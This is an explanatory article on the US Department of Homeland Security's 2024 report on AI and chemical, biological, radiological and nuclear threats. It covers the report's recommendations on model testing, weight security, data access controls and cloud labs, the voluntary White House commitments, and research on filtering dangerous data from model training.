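# Recommendations of the US Department of Homeland Security's 2024 report to the President on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

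## What was the report, and what was it asked to recommend?

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave President Joe Biden a report on how artificial intelligence could help or hinder attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office wrote it under Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, and DHS published it that June. Its non-binding recommendations concerned AI developers, holders of scientific data, laboratories and government agencies. The order that commissioned the report was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the office that wrote it had ceased to exist by May 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

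This account is based on press reports that quote the document and on interviews with Callahan, not on the document itself. Each quotation from the document is credited to the outlet that printed it.

### The mandate

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main directive on AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 specific actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Section 4.4 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce such threats and how AI might help counter them (Federal Register, 2023). He had to consult the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White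 House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to draw on experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside organisations that test models. He then had to submit a report to the President assessing which types of AI model might present CBRN risks and recommending what to do about them.

Biden's order invited proposals for binding rules but did not require them. It asked for recommendations for "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment, publication and use of AI models, including "requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails". The word "requirements" implies obligation, but "or overseeing" left room for milder measures. The CWMD Office mostly recommended such measures, in the form of guidance, standards and training that people could take up voluntarily.

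Other parts of the same order contained binding rules. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. The order counted one as dual-use if it could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making CBRN weapons substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire. Companies had to disclose how they protected their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Companies also had to disclose the results of red teaming, which is testing a model by trying to make it behave dangerously so that the developer can correct the fault. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to models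 trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Biden assigned several related questions to other agencies. Commerce was to report on models whose weights anyone can download, the Office of Science and Technology Policy was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, and the Defense Department was to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. This may explain some of what the CWMD Office left out. Callahan told Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, that open-source models were not the focus of her report.

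### The office, its sources and the two releases

Congress created the CWMD Office in December 2018. Its mission under the U.S. Code is to coordinate with other federal efforts and develop the department's strategy to "plan for, detect, and protect against" unauthorised CBRN materials and attacks. In practice, it supplied detectors, training and exercises to bodies such as the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and city police forces. On the Washington AI Network podcast (2024), Callahan described this work as "left of boom", meaning before an attack. After an attack, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Energy Department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency take over. The office was small. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, her testimony to a House subcommittee that March, Callahan (2024) gave its budget request for the coming year as $418 million, with 259 federal staff.

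The office was also at risk of closing. In October 2023 the House of Representatives had no speaker and could pass nothing, and aides to the responsible committees told Government Executive (2023) that they were looking for any way to keep the office from lapsing. Callahan testified that 24 federal employees, about a tenth of the total, left between that October and the following February, a period that covered most of the time available for the report. She later said that the report demonstrated the office's "value proposition". She also praised the work and the cooperation behind it, but she had a stake in both.

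The consultation seems to have been broad. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her staff had spoken to "every one of the major large language model developers", international allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics, and had then repeatedly circulated the findings to the other agencies. FedScoop's *DHS official*, an interview from May 2024, adds the Energy Department and model evaluators. Those consulted were insiders and experts, as the order had prescribed.

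DHS published the report in two steps. On 29 April 2024 it released a fact sheet and selected portions, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted at the time met the 180-day deadline. Biden's advisers then recommended making the whole document public. Accounts differ on when DHS published it. MeriTalk, which gives the length as 24 pages, says Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) says Monday 24 June. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also refers to a DHS statement on the Monday. DHS may have posted the file on the Friday and announced it after the weekend, but no account confirms this.

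### Why chemistry and biology

The order covered all four kinds of weapon, but the report concentrates on chemical and biological ones. Callahan told FedScoop that much chemical and biological research is on the open internet, where AI developers can collect it for training, and that some is already in their models. Radiological and nuclear research is more often on closed networks or in classified systems. She also said that AI tools for chemistry and biology were further along. She repeated this point when Nover asked whether the choice reflected which threats would arrive soonest more than which would be worst, and said that any such attack was "low probability, but high impact".

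The CWMD Office left radiological and nuclear questions to the Energy Department, which has the government's nuclear expertise and was preparing a separate, classified report on AI and nuclear threats. An Energy Department spokesperson told FedScoop in May 2024 that this work was still going on. The public report therefore contains little about nuclear threats, although "nuclear" is in its title.

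### What the office found

The report's central finding was that AI would lower barriers for everyone, well-meaning or not. It warned of "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted by Bloomberg Government. Publicly available tools could make it easier to find information about such weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). The same tools help legitimate researchers design molecules and plan experiments, so restricting harmful uses can also hamper legitimate research. The office considered both general foundation models and biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that predict or design biological molecules or sequences.

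It was less sure how much this mattered yet. Axios' *DHS* reported that some chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates, invented results and doubtful data, and that the office expected further development to make them more accurate. Callahan also considered it still hard to get from a design on a computer to a real substance or organism, a step the report calls the "digital-to-physical frontier". In May 2024 she compared a chatbot to having an undergraduate biology student on one's shoulder, whose help stayed mostly on the screen. She estimated that the risk of its crossing into real life was three to five years away, between 2027 and 2029. Cloud labs, which are automated laboratories where customers order and run experiments remotely, could make that step easier, and Nextgov relayed the office's concern that such customers might stay anonymous.

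Callahan was blunter on the podcast of 1 July 2024, saying that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier." That judgement was about the models of mid-2024 and cannot be applied to later ones. Some headlines seem to conflict with it slightly. *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024), an ABC News report on the April excerpts, led with the warning that AI will make such attacks easier. The two statements are compatible because the office was forecasting future risk. Callahan argued for acting early so that guardrails would be in place before the danger was, "instead of in five years". Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official on the National Security Council, told Barr that AI was more likely to help with research and theoretical design than with manufacture and use, especially for nuclear weapons.

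Another finding was that the companies all tested their models, but each in its own way. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their ordinary safety and security teams, and some asked the government to look at what they were building. She had seen the same pattern in online advertising in the early 2000s, when companies agreed to regulate themselves under loose standards with no real enforcement. Each applied the standards differently, and the result, she said, was "a race to the bottom" in which firms could claim to comply without quite doing so. The analogy is a fair argument for common standards but a weaker one for voluntary standards, because by her own account the advertising scheme lacked enforcement as well as clear rules.

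The report, quoted by Axios, attributed uneven testing to "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise" and to the dual-use nature of the science. Even a well-meaning tester can hardly tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one without knowing which details matter in a weapons programme. This is why the office wanted industry, government and academia to keep talking.

The report also noted "known limitations in existing U.S. biological and chemical security regulations and enforcement", as quoted by Nextgov. The office warned that these limitations, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. Barr described this as a "lack of regulations", which is stronger than the original. As an example of the limitations, Callahan told Nover it "would be great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in force.

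The office found no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. Export controls, intellectual property law and foreign investment screening each cover part of the problem, and a different agency administers each. Callahan called this both a weakness and a strength, because the government had no unified front but could address a threat in several ways. She said she had grown "more sanguine" while studying the question.

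The mandate also covered AI's benefits, and the CWMD Office described some. AI could help with disease surveillance and diagnostics, according to Nextgov, and with tracing an attack to its source or checking compliance with weapons treaties, according to Axios. The office was already using AI in cargo screening and biosurveillance.

### The voluntary commitments, and the case against leading with rules

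The office built on existing voluntary commitments rather than calling for legislation. Leading AI companies had been making these safety pledges to the White House since July 2023. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the first seven signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

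The July text is in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). The companies promised internal and external red teaming, with significant attention to "bio, chemical, and radiological risks". They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report faults. But pledges that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than any then released, which would normally exclude a specialised biological design tool. The text also did not explain how testing for a chemical risk differs from testing for a biological one. Callahan found the pledges "pretty generic", and much of what her office recommended was meant to make them more specific.

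She chose not to start with regulation because she saw it as reactive. She told FedScoop that both Biden and the DHS secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, took this view, and that a rule would probably address "yesterday's problem". She proposed writing standards with the developers first, then using existing law where enforcement was needed, and going to Congress only for the gaps that remained. Less than a year earlier, the White House had presented the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and had said that managing AI's risks would require new laws. The two positions can be reconciled as a matter of timing, but the office treated the commitments as a foundation rather than as the stopgap the White House had introduced.

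Nextgov wrote that the report's findings "are not enforceable mandates". According to MeriTalk, Mayorkas described the report's purpose as providing "longer-term objectives" and guiding "potential interagency follow-on policy". Others would have to act on it, though some measures would not need a statute. For example, a database owner can introduce a know-your-customer check, which means verifying who users are and why they want access before granting it. A safe harbor, which protects people from legal penalty when they report a hazard or their own mistake, is harder to introduce because a company or laboratory cannot promise on the government's behalf that nobody will prosecute. Callahan conceded to Nover that a safe harbor "may need regulation".

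## What did it ask of AI developers?

The leading AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models and protect unreleased model weights. The CWMD Office wanted to specify how they should do both. It also wanted tighter control over specialised scientific tools, which the commitments mostly did not cover.

### Testing before and after release

The broadest proposal, as quoted by FedScoop, was for "a standard framework for the release of AI models". Outside testers would evaluate and red-team a model before release, and reports of hazards found later would add to what was known about foundation models. The companies had already promised outside red teaming, so the main change would have been a shared procedure in place of each company's own. Callahan said that government, industry and academia would have to develop such procedures together. The press accounts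 do not say who would choose the testers, who would receive the hazard reports, or whether a bad result would delay a release.

AI developers' published safety practices left gaps to fill. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown red teaming for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report faults. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would also score zero, so the scores may understate actual compliance.

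The office also wanted the federal government to write evaluation standards for language models. FedScoop reported that these would contain "questions or lines of questioning" and "thresholds for unacceptably dangerous responses", but found it unclear what this would entail. One plausible reading is that evaluators would ask every model the same probing questions and mark the answers on the same scale. Setting the thresholds would be the hard part, because an answer can be dangerous either by revealing something secret or by assembling harmless-looking public facts into what Callahan called "a mosaic". The stated purpose was "to improve the models", which suggests the standards were meant more to find weaknesses than to decide whether a model could be released.

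Such questions are themselves a risk, because readers can learn what matters from a list of what examiners look for. Callahan told the Washington AI Network that experts would have to put their knowledge into unclassified form without turning it into "a specific recipe". She expected the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute to help.

Companies meanwhile set their own thresholds and decided how to interpret them. Anthropic's was whether a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use CBRN weapons, as quoted in a 2025 forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* When Anthropic released Opus 4 that year, it said it could not rule this out. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* reports that several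 leading laboratories had added restrictions for similar reasons by 2026, but that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models.

The office proposed that the government train model evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats to help them judge doubtful answers. Trainees would need background checks or security clearances because the training would cover sensitive material. This measure dealt more directly than any other with the uneven access to expertise that the office had blamed for uneven testing. FedScoop's account does not specify who would pay for the training or whether foreign staff could qualify.

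### Weights, code and specialised tools

In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the office called for guardrails against "reverse engineering, loss, or leakage of sensitive AI model weights", whether by states or anyone else. These could include cybersecurity training and programmes to detect employees who steal or leak. MeriTalk does not name an addressee, but it must be mainly the developers, since they hold the weights. A thief can retrain a stolen model to drop its safeguards, and the developer can neither stop this nor see how the model is used. The office apparently did not define which weights were "sensitive" or how strong a defence against a foreign intelligence service should be.

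The companies had published the least evidence about security. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 a zero for weight security and none full marks, and only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-risk programme. Some of the zeros have innocent explanations, since companies have reason to keep security arrangements quiet and some signatories largely do not develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each disclosed enough to score two thirds, so the need for secrecy does not fully explain why the others disclosed less.

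The office also wanted the government to support "granular release practices" for model weights and source code that developers choose to publish. According to Nextgov, this was part of proposed federal guidance for biological design tools and for foundation models specific to biology or chemistry. FedScoop reports the proposal without that limit. Nextgov's version is more detailed and probably closer to the original, in which case the proposal would not have covered general chatbots.

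Neither outlet explains "granular", but it presumably means releasing a model partly or gradually instead of all at once or not at all. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, described two ways to do this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). With structured access, a developer might give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. With staged release, it publishes components gradually, so that problems can surface before the next stage begins. Staged release works only if the developer is willing to stop, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

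The office wanted developers to set "heightened standards" of access, in MeriTalk's paraphrase, for the riskiest specialised tools. Its examples were biological design tools and chemical retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a target molecule to possible ways of making it. FedScoop reports that the office also mentioned know-your-customer checks for high-risk tools and services. The office pointed to Secure by Design as a model. This federal cybersecurity initiative urges software makers to build in protection from the start rather than leave it to customers.

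This measure went further than the White House commitments. It was also among the most practical, since a company that runs a tool on its own servers can refuse a user at once. The checks would do little to control who uses a tool that anyone can download and run privately. The press accounts do not explain which tools would count as high-risk, what would make a user legitimate, or how a small university group would pay for the checks.

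### Who would do the testing

Callahan told the Washington AI Network that her office would give developers benchmarks and "things to look for as they do their own red teaming". She did not want the government to red-team private companies' models. She compared this approach with how her office trains and equips city police forces to detect threats without replacing them. With this guidance, developers could recognise a chemical or biological hazard and remove it, or keep the material out of the model from the start.

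She told Nover the aim was "pathway defeat". An attacker has to turn an idea into a formula and then into a usable weapon, and guidance should help developers and others block the attacker at several points in that process. An imperfect safeguard in a model could still be worth having, because the attacker would face further obstacles.

This division of labour makes sense because government specialists know what makes a weapon work but have limited access to unreleased models, while developers have the models but often lack the specialists. But a company would largely be assessing its own models. Third-party red teaming would reduce that problem, unless the company picked a friendly tester and kept the results to itself.

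### The lesson of online advertising

Callahan drew on her own career to argue for common guidance. As a lawyer in private practice, she had helped industry organisations define self-regulatory practices for online information, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Mary Ellen Callahan, ’97*. Advertisers had agreed to disclose how they tracked people and to let them opt out, partly to avoid legislation. She blamed loose standards for the advertisers' "race to the bottom", and wanted AI developers to have precise standards before they started one too.

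The history of the Network Advertising Initiative, the self-regulatory body that online advertising companies announced in 1999, supports her point about loose standards. In 2011 almost half its members left tracking cookies on the computers of people who had opted out, according to a Stanford study reported in MediaPost's *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out*. This did not necessarily break the rules, because members had to stop targeting advertisements at these people but were not specifically required to stop collecting data.

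Clearer rules were not enough either. In *AdChoices?*, Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011) checked the Initiative's 66 members against ten requirements. One fairly specific rule called for a "clear, meaningful and prominent link" about data collection on every page with behavioural advertising, which is based on a person's past browsing. The researchers examined 164 pages that probably carried such advertising and found a notice on 35% of them. The companies' own privacy policies did better, with 83% meeting all but one of the requirements. The low figure for links may partly reflect a slow start, since the link scheme had been running for only about five months and compliance was rising.

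In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, praised the Network Advertising Initiative's principles as "a solid self-regulatory scheme". It also asked Congress for "backstop legislation", because self-regulation could not reach "recalcitrant and bad actors", newcomers or companies that dropped out. Congress never passed it. Nine companies had founded the scheme, but by 2002 it had two members, according to *The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a highly critical report for the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group. Dixon attributes the decline to the industry feeling less pressure to reform.

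Membership recovered after the FTC returned to the subject later in the decade. It rose from 34 companies in January 2010 to 66 a year later, and to nearly 100 according to the Network Advertising Initiative's *2012 Annual Compliance Report* (2012). By then the body had a compliance team that reviewed members every year. Online advertising was also growing, so regulators' attention cannot explain the whole rise. But this suggests that companies take a voluntary scheme more seriously when they expect a law if it fails.

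### Would anyone check?

Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, pointed out to Callahan that the AI commitments were voluntary and that "no one's really judging" whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor the commitments. They published what they call the first comprehensive assessment two years after the first companies signed. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had joined a year later than most.

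In reply, Callahan returned to the subject of advertising. She then said the AI commitments might have legal consequences, though she declined to speak as a lawyer. She was more definite with Nover, telling him "there could even be civil penalties" for companies that broke them. Otherwise, she would rely on existing laws and add new ones only to fill gaps. In her earlier interview with FedScoop, she had suggested that copyright law could apply if someone used protected research to create a threat.

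Online advertising also shows that a voluntary promise can lead to an enforcement case. In 2012 the FTC announced that Google would pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies it had placed on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser. Google had told these users that Safari's default settings would block the cookies. It had also advertised its membership of the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code required members to disclose how they collected data.

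But the FTC fined Google for violating an October 2011 settlement, not simply for breaking a voluntary code. Google had agreed in that settlement not to misrepresent its privacy practices, and, as JD Supra explains, the charge about the advertising code also rested on it. If an AI company with no such order against it made a deceptive promise, the FTC could act, but for a first offence it would generally order the company to stop, and fine it only if it then broke the order.

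The wording of the AI commitments would make even a first case difficult. Two members of Wang's team scored each company independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 judgements, largely because the text was ambiguous. A general promise to give "significant attention" to biological risks is too vague to prove false, unlike Google's statement to Safari users. This is perhaps the best argument for the precise guidance Callahan wanted. With precise standards, a willing company would know what to do and a regulator would have something to enforce.

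Some evidence suggests that guidance helps by itself. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes technical advice on safety, averaged 74% in Wang's scoring, against 41% for the other ten companies. But they are also among the largest developers, and all of them signed in the first round, so the advice may not be the reason they scored higher. AI companies also have less reason to cheat than advertisers, who profited from tracking people who had opted out. No developer gains from helping someone make a weapon, though developers do lose money when tests delay a release or safeguards turn away paying customers.

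On balance, the precedent supports clear standards, checks on compliance, and a credible penalty for violations. The office proposed the standards and some of the checks but left the penalty for later, which is a weakness in a plan meant to prevent attacks. Callahan disliked regulation because it responds to past problems, but suing a company over a broken promise does too, and in this field the harm could be irreversible.

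### The dispute over open weights

Publishing a model's weights makes most of these controls harder to apply. Axios treated the report as central to the debate over open models, writing that national security officials were "echoing the report's argument" that such models would make it easier to engineer pathogens. Callahan told Nover that open-source models were not the report's focus and that she cared more about "the content of the models", open or not. She had told FedScoop only that open-source AI had "pros and cons".

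Axios probably read too much into the text. The passages the press quotes are about publicly available AI tools, which include chatbots whose weights are private. But Callahan's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a closed model with dangerous content still has safeguards and a company monitoring its use. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of altered open models, with every guardrail deliberately removed, are already available online. What an open model learned in training therefore matters even more, which fits Callahan's preference for keeping sensitive data out of training.

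The President had given the question of open weights to the Commerce Department, and NTIA answered it in July 2024 after receiving 332 public comments. It weighed marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and other existing technology already make possible. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government gather evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign, and be ready to restrict access if one appeared. NTIA was willing to consider compulsory audits "if appropriate", which was firmer than anything the CWMD Office is known to have asked of developers.

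That judgement applied to the models of mid-2024, and NTIA acknowledged that waiting had a weakness, because proof that a model was too dangerous to publish might arrive only after someone had published it. NTIA also considered other options, including mandatory staged release and government review of model licences. It noted that supporters of restrictions argued that limits on models trained on biological data could raise the barrier to biological weapons.

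In *Beyond the Binary*, dated July 2025 and posted online in February 2026, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that developers still had no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. They propose tiers of openness, with wider release only for models whose developers can show that the risks are manageable. They note that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models at the time without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Without a common standard, one company's caution gives only brief protection, because another company can freely publish a comparable model after minimal testing.

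## What did it ask of those who hold scientific data and run laboratories?

Besides AI developers, the CWMD Office addressed the people who hold the scientific data that models learn from, and those who run laboratories.

### Public databases and subscription databases

The office wanted criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection of sensitive chemical and biological data" from "publicly accessible databases on which AI could train", as quoted by FedScoop. Its example was sequence information linked to disease or toxicity. "Exclusion" presumably means leaving data out of a public database, and "protection" means keeping it where only approved users can reach it. "Tactical" suggests that the office meant selected items rather than whole fields of research.

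Nextgov paraphrases the measure as guidance on keeping such data out of "public training materials for large language models", which would leave most of the work to chatbot developers. FedScoop's version would affect any model that might train on a database, including biological design tools, and would require the people who run the databases to act. FedScoop is more reliable here because it quotes the original sentence. Neither outlet says who the measure was addressed to, so it is an inference that the office meant database owners and the journals and agencies that publish data.

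Callahan told FedScoop that it would be "very hard to protect that existing content right now from AI", referring to material already online. Deleting a file from one database does not remove copies elsewhere, so the criteria would matter mostly for data not yet published.

She was more hopeful about specialised chemical and biological databases that are behind firewalls and charge for access. She proposed a know-your-customer check for these, which would let biologists keep using the data but make it harder for an attacker to get in. When FedScoop asked whether academic organisations were open to this, she declined to answer about these databases specifically, but said people across the board were "very supportive of having appropriate controls around sensitive data". It is easier to support controls in general than on a database one uses every week. An identity check also wouldn't stop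 an approved customer from passing on what they download.

### Does leaving data out work?

The office had little public evidence on whether leaving information out of a model's training data keeps the model from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provided better evidence a year later in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on text from which they had first removed documents related to biological threats.

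Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and flagged any document with at least two of them. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller set used at the end. A milder version used a second model to reread the flagged documents in the smaller set and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed from that set to about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

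The researchers then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers side by side, and they showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers also tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant scientific papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). It held up more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

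O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many. They think an attacker may have more trouble finding good material to train on, and note that the makers of their test questions and the accompanying documents reported spending over $200,000 to produce them. If good material is the harder part, filtering and data protection support each other, because a gap in a model's knowledge lasts longer when the missing data are hard to get.

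The experiment has other limits. The models were small and weaker than others of their size, and multiple-choice questions do not measure whether anyone could build a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this could be useful when the developer controls access to the model. The developer could let it consult a sensitive database only when serving trusted users, which is close to what Callahan wanted for subscription databases.

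The effect on legitimate research is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general ability because those subjects overlap with the filtered material, so their finding of no measurable loss does not show what a vaccine researcher would lose. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a choice between leaving in some dangerous content and throwing away useful data with it. In that experiment, a weak filter removed only Wikipedia's biology articles, while a strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Confining the unwanted knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can later erase gave a better balance than either filter.

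Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that most leading AI laboratories already do some basic data filtering. They note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some capabilities but warns of high costs, filtering errors and poorer datasets.

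Newer methods may make the effect last longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out one subject, medicine, and also actively suppressed it during training. Their billion-weight model then needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Nobody has yet shown the same gain for knowledge of weapons.

### Models trained without viruses

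Some developers of biological models have made such exclusions voluntarily. The makers of ESM3, which designs proteins, left viral proteins out of the training data for its open version. The makers of Evo 2, which works with DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. Both models then did noticeably worse on tasks involving the missing viruses, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*.

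The most thorough test so far is by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some versions on every protein in a large public database and left viral proteins out of the training data for others. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, taking out 4.8% of the database in total.

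Filtering viral proteins out of the training data mainly reduced performance on viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. In one task, models predicted how a mutation changes a protein. With viral proteins in the training data, the largest model did clearly better on them than the smallest. Without them, the gain was only about 36% as large, with a wide margin of error, but on other proteins it was 99% as large. This is good news for legitimate users who do not work on viruses. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and some families showed almost none.

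The filtering could also be reversed at modest cost. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, even the largest recovered nearly all of its lost performance. They did not count the cost of finding the sequences, because most are already public. Callahan had called such data very hard to protect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights openly. The results make that a weak reason when the missing data are publicly available.

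Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to control access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to controlling data, because their models learned about a family of viruses mainly from examples of that family and did not readily generalize from other families. But they tested only one type of model, trained each version once, and measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. There is no accepted way to estimate that ability from prediction skill.

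### Which data, and who decides?

The press accounts say that the office wanted criteria for sensitive data, but they do not include any. Almost two years later, Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security as saying that developers still had no expert-backed guidance and were making their "best guess". In written testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) had recommended that the White House science office formalise a targeted framework for biological data controls.

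Pannu also co-wrote the most detailed proposal, with Bloomfield and colleagues. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The vast majority falls into level 0 and would stay open. Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, for which access would be managed and use logged. Users would have to prove their identity at level 2 and get approval for their purpose at level 3. Level 4 covers data on virus variants more dangerous than the natural ones and would require screening in advance.

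At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results would come out. Several health databases already work this way, though not for training large AI models. This addresses the weakness of a simple identity check, because approved users never get a copy of the data to pass on.

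Bloomfield and colleagues accept Callahan's point about existing material and apply their rules only to newly created data. Otherwise they go well beyond the CWMD Office. They want Congress to set up an independent board, bind all scientists rather than only those with federal grants, and guarantee quick decisions and a right of appeal. They base their levels on the assumption that a model learns more from laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves than from its genetic sequence alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if this approach proves powerful enough.

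The main objection is that vaccine designers need the same data. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research they relied on might have fallen into level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in early 2020 a panel would have had to do so before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The post otherwise praises the proposal, but calls for an exception that would apply without a committee's decision.

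Access rules can also favour established scientists, who can produce their own data or obtain special permission. Rivera (2025) raises this concern in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the research consortium EBRC, and suggests a "passport" to reduce the burden. Researchers would complete screening and training once and then use the passport for every later project, as they already do for a large US collection of genetic and medical records. He would limit controls to the most hazardous data and does not regard filtering as a main defence. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd 2026), also written for EBRC, presents managed access partly as a way to make scattered American data easier to use. Researchers would have more reason to accept access rules that came with better data.

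### Cloud labs and the responsible official

Callahan was optimistic largely because "the physical creation of these threats remains hard," as she told Nover. An attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and a chatbot doesn't supply the equipment or materials. The office's laboratory measures were meant to keep these threats hard to create.

Cloud labs could lower the barrier, since their customers need neither equipment nor laboratory skill. Nextgov reports that the office wanted more oversight of who gets access to them, but doesn't specify what form that oversight should take. Checking customers' identities would be the obvious start, given the worry about anonymity. It would not be enough, since a verified customer can still order a dangerous experiment, and a lab that sees only one part of a larger project may not recognise the danger. In her testimony, Pannu recommended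 that Congress fund the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track autonomous robotics in biology, along with language models and AI agents.

The office suggested that biological laboratories consider appointing a responsible official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", as quoted by FedScoop. The accounts do not describe the job. It would be sensible for the official to review risky AI-generated designs before anyone orders materials, and to advise staff who are unsure. The measure is mild, and the official would add little without the power to stop an experiment.

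The office also wanted what Callahan called a "culture of responsibility". She described it to Nover with the slogan "if you see something, say something", which she meant to apply to suppliers as well as laboratory staff. A salesperson may be the first to notice that an order makes no sense for the customer who placed it. She was also concerned about accidents, which background checks do not prevent, and told FedScoop that well-meaning people could cause harm unintentionally.

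### How strong is the physical barrier?

Many protein designers share Callahan's view. Rivera reports that at a workshop in January 2025, several of them argued that a computer design is not a hazard until someone makes the protein, and that finding a design that works takes extensive testing. He agrees that this was true of the tools available then, but expects better tools to need less testing. He also notes that physical production comes late in the process, so if a safeguard there fails, few others remain. Among other measures, he proposes regular stress tests for companies that make DNA to order and research into software that can predict what an unfamiliar protein does.

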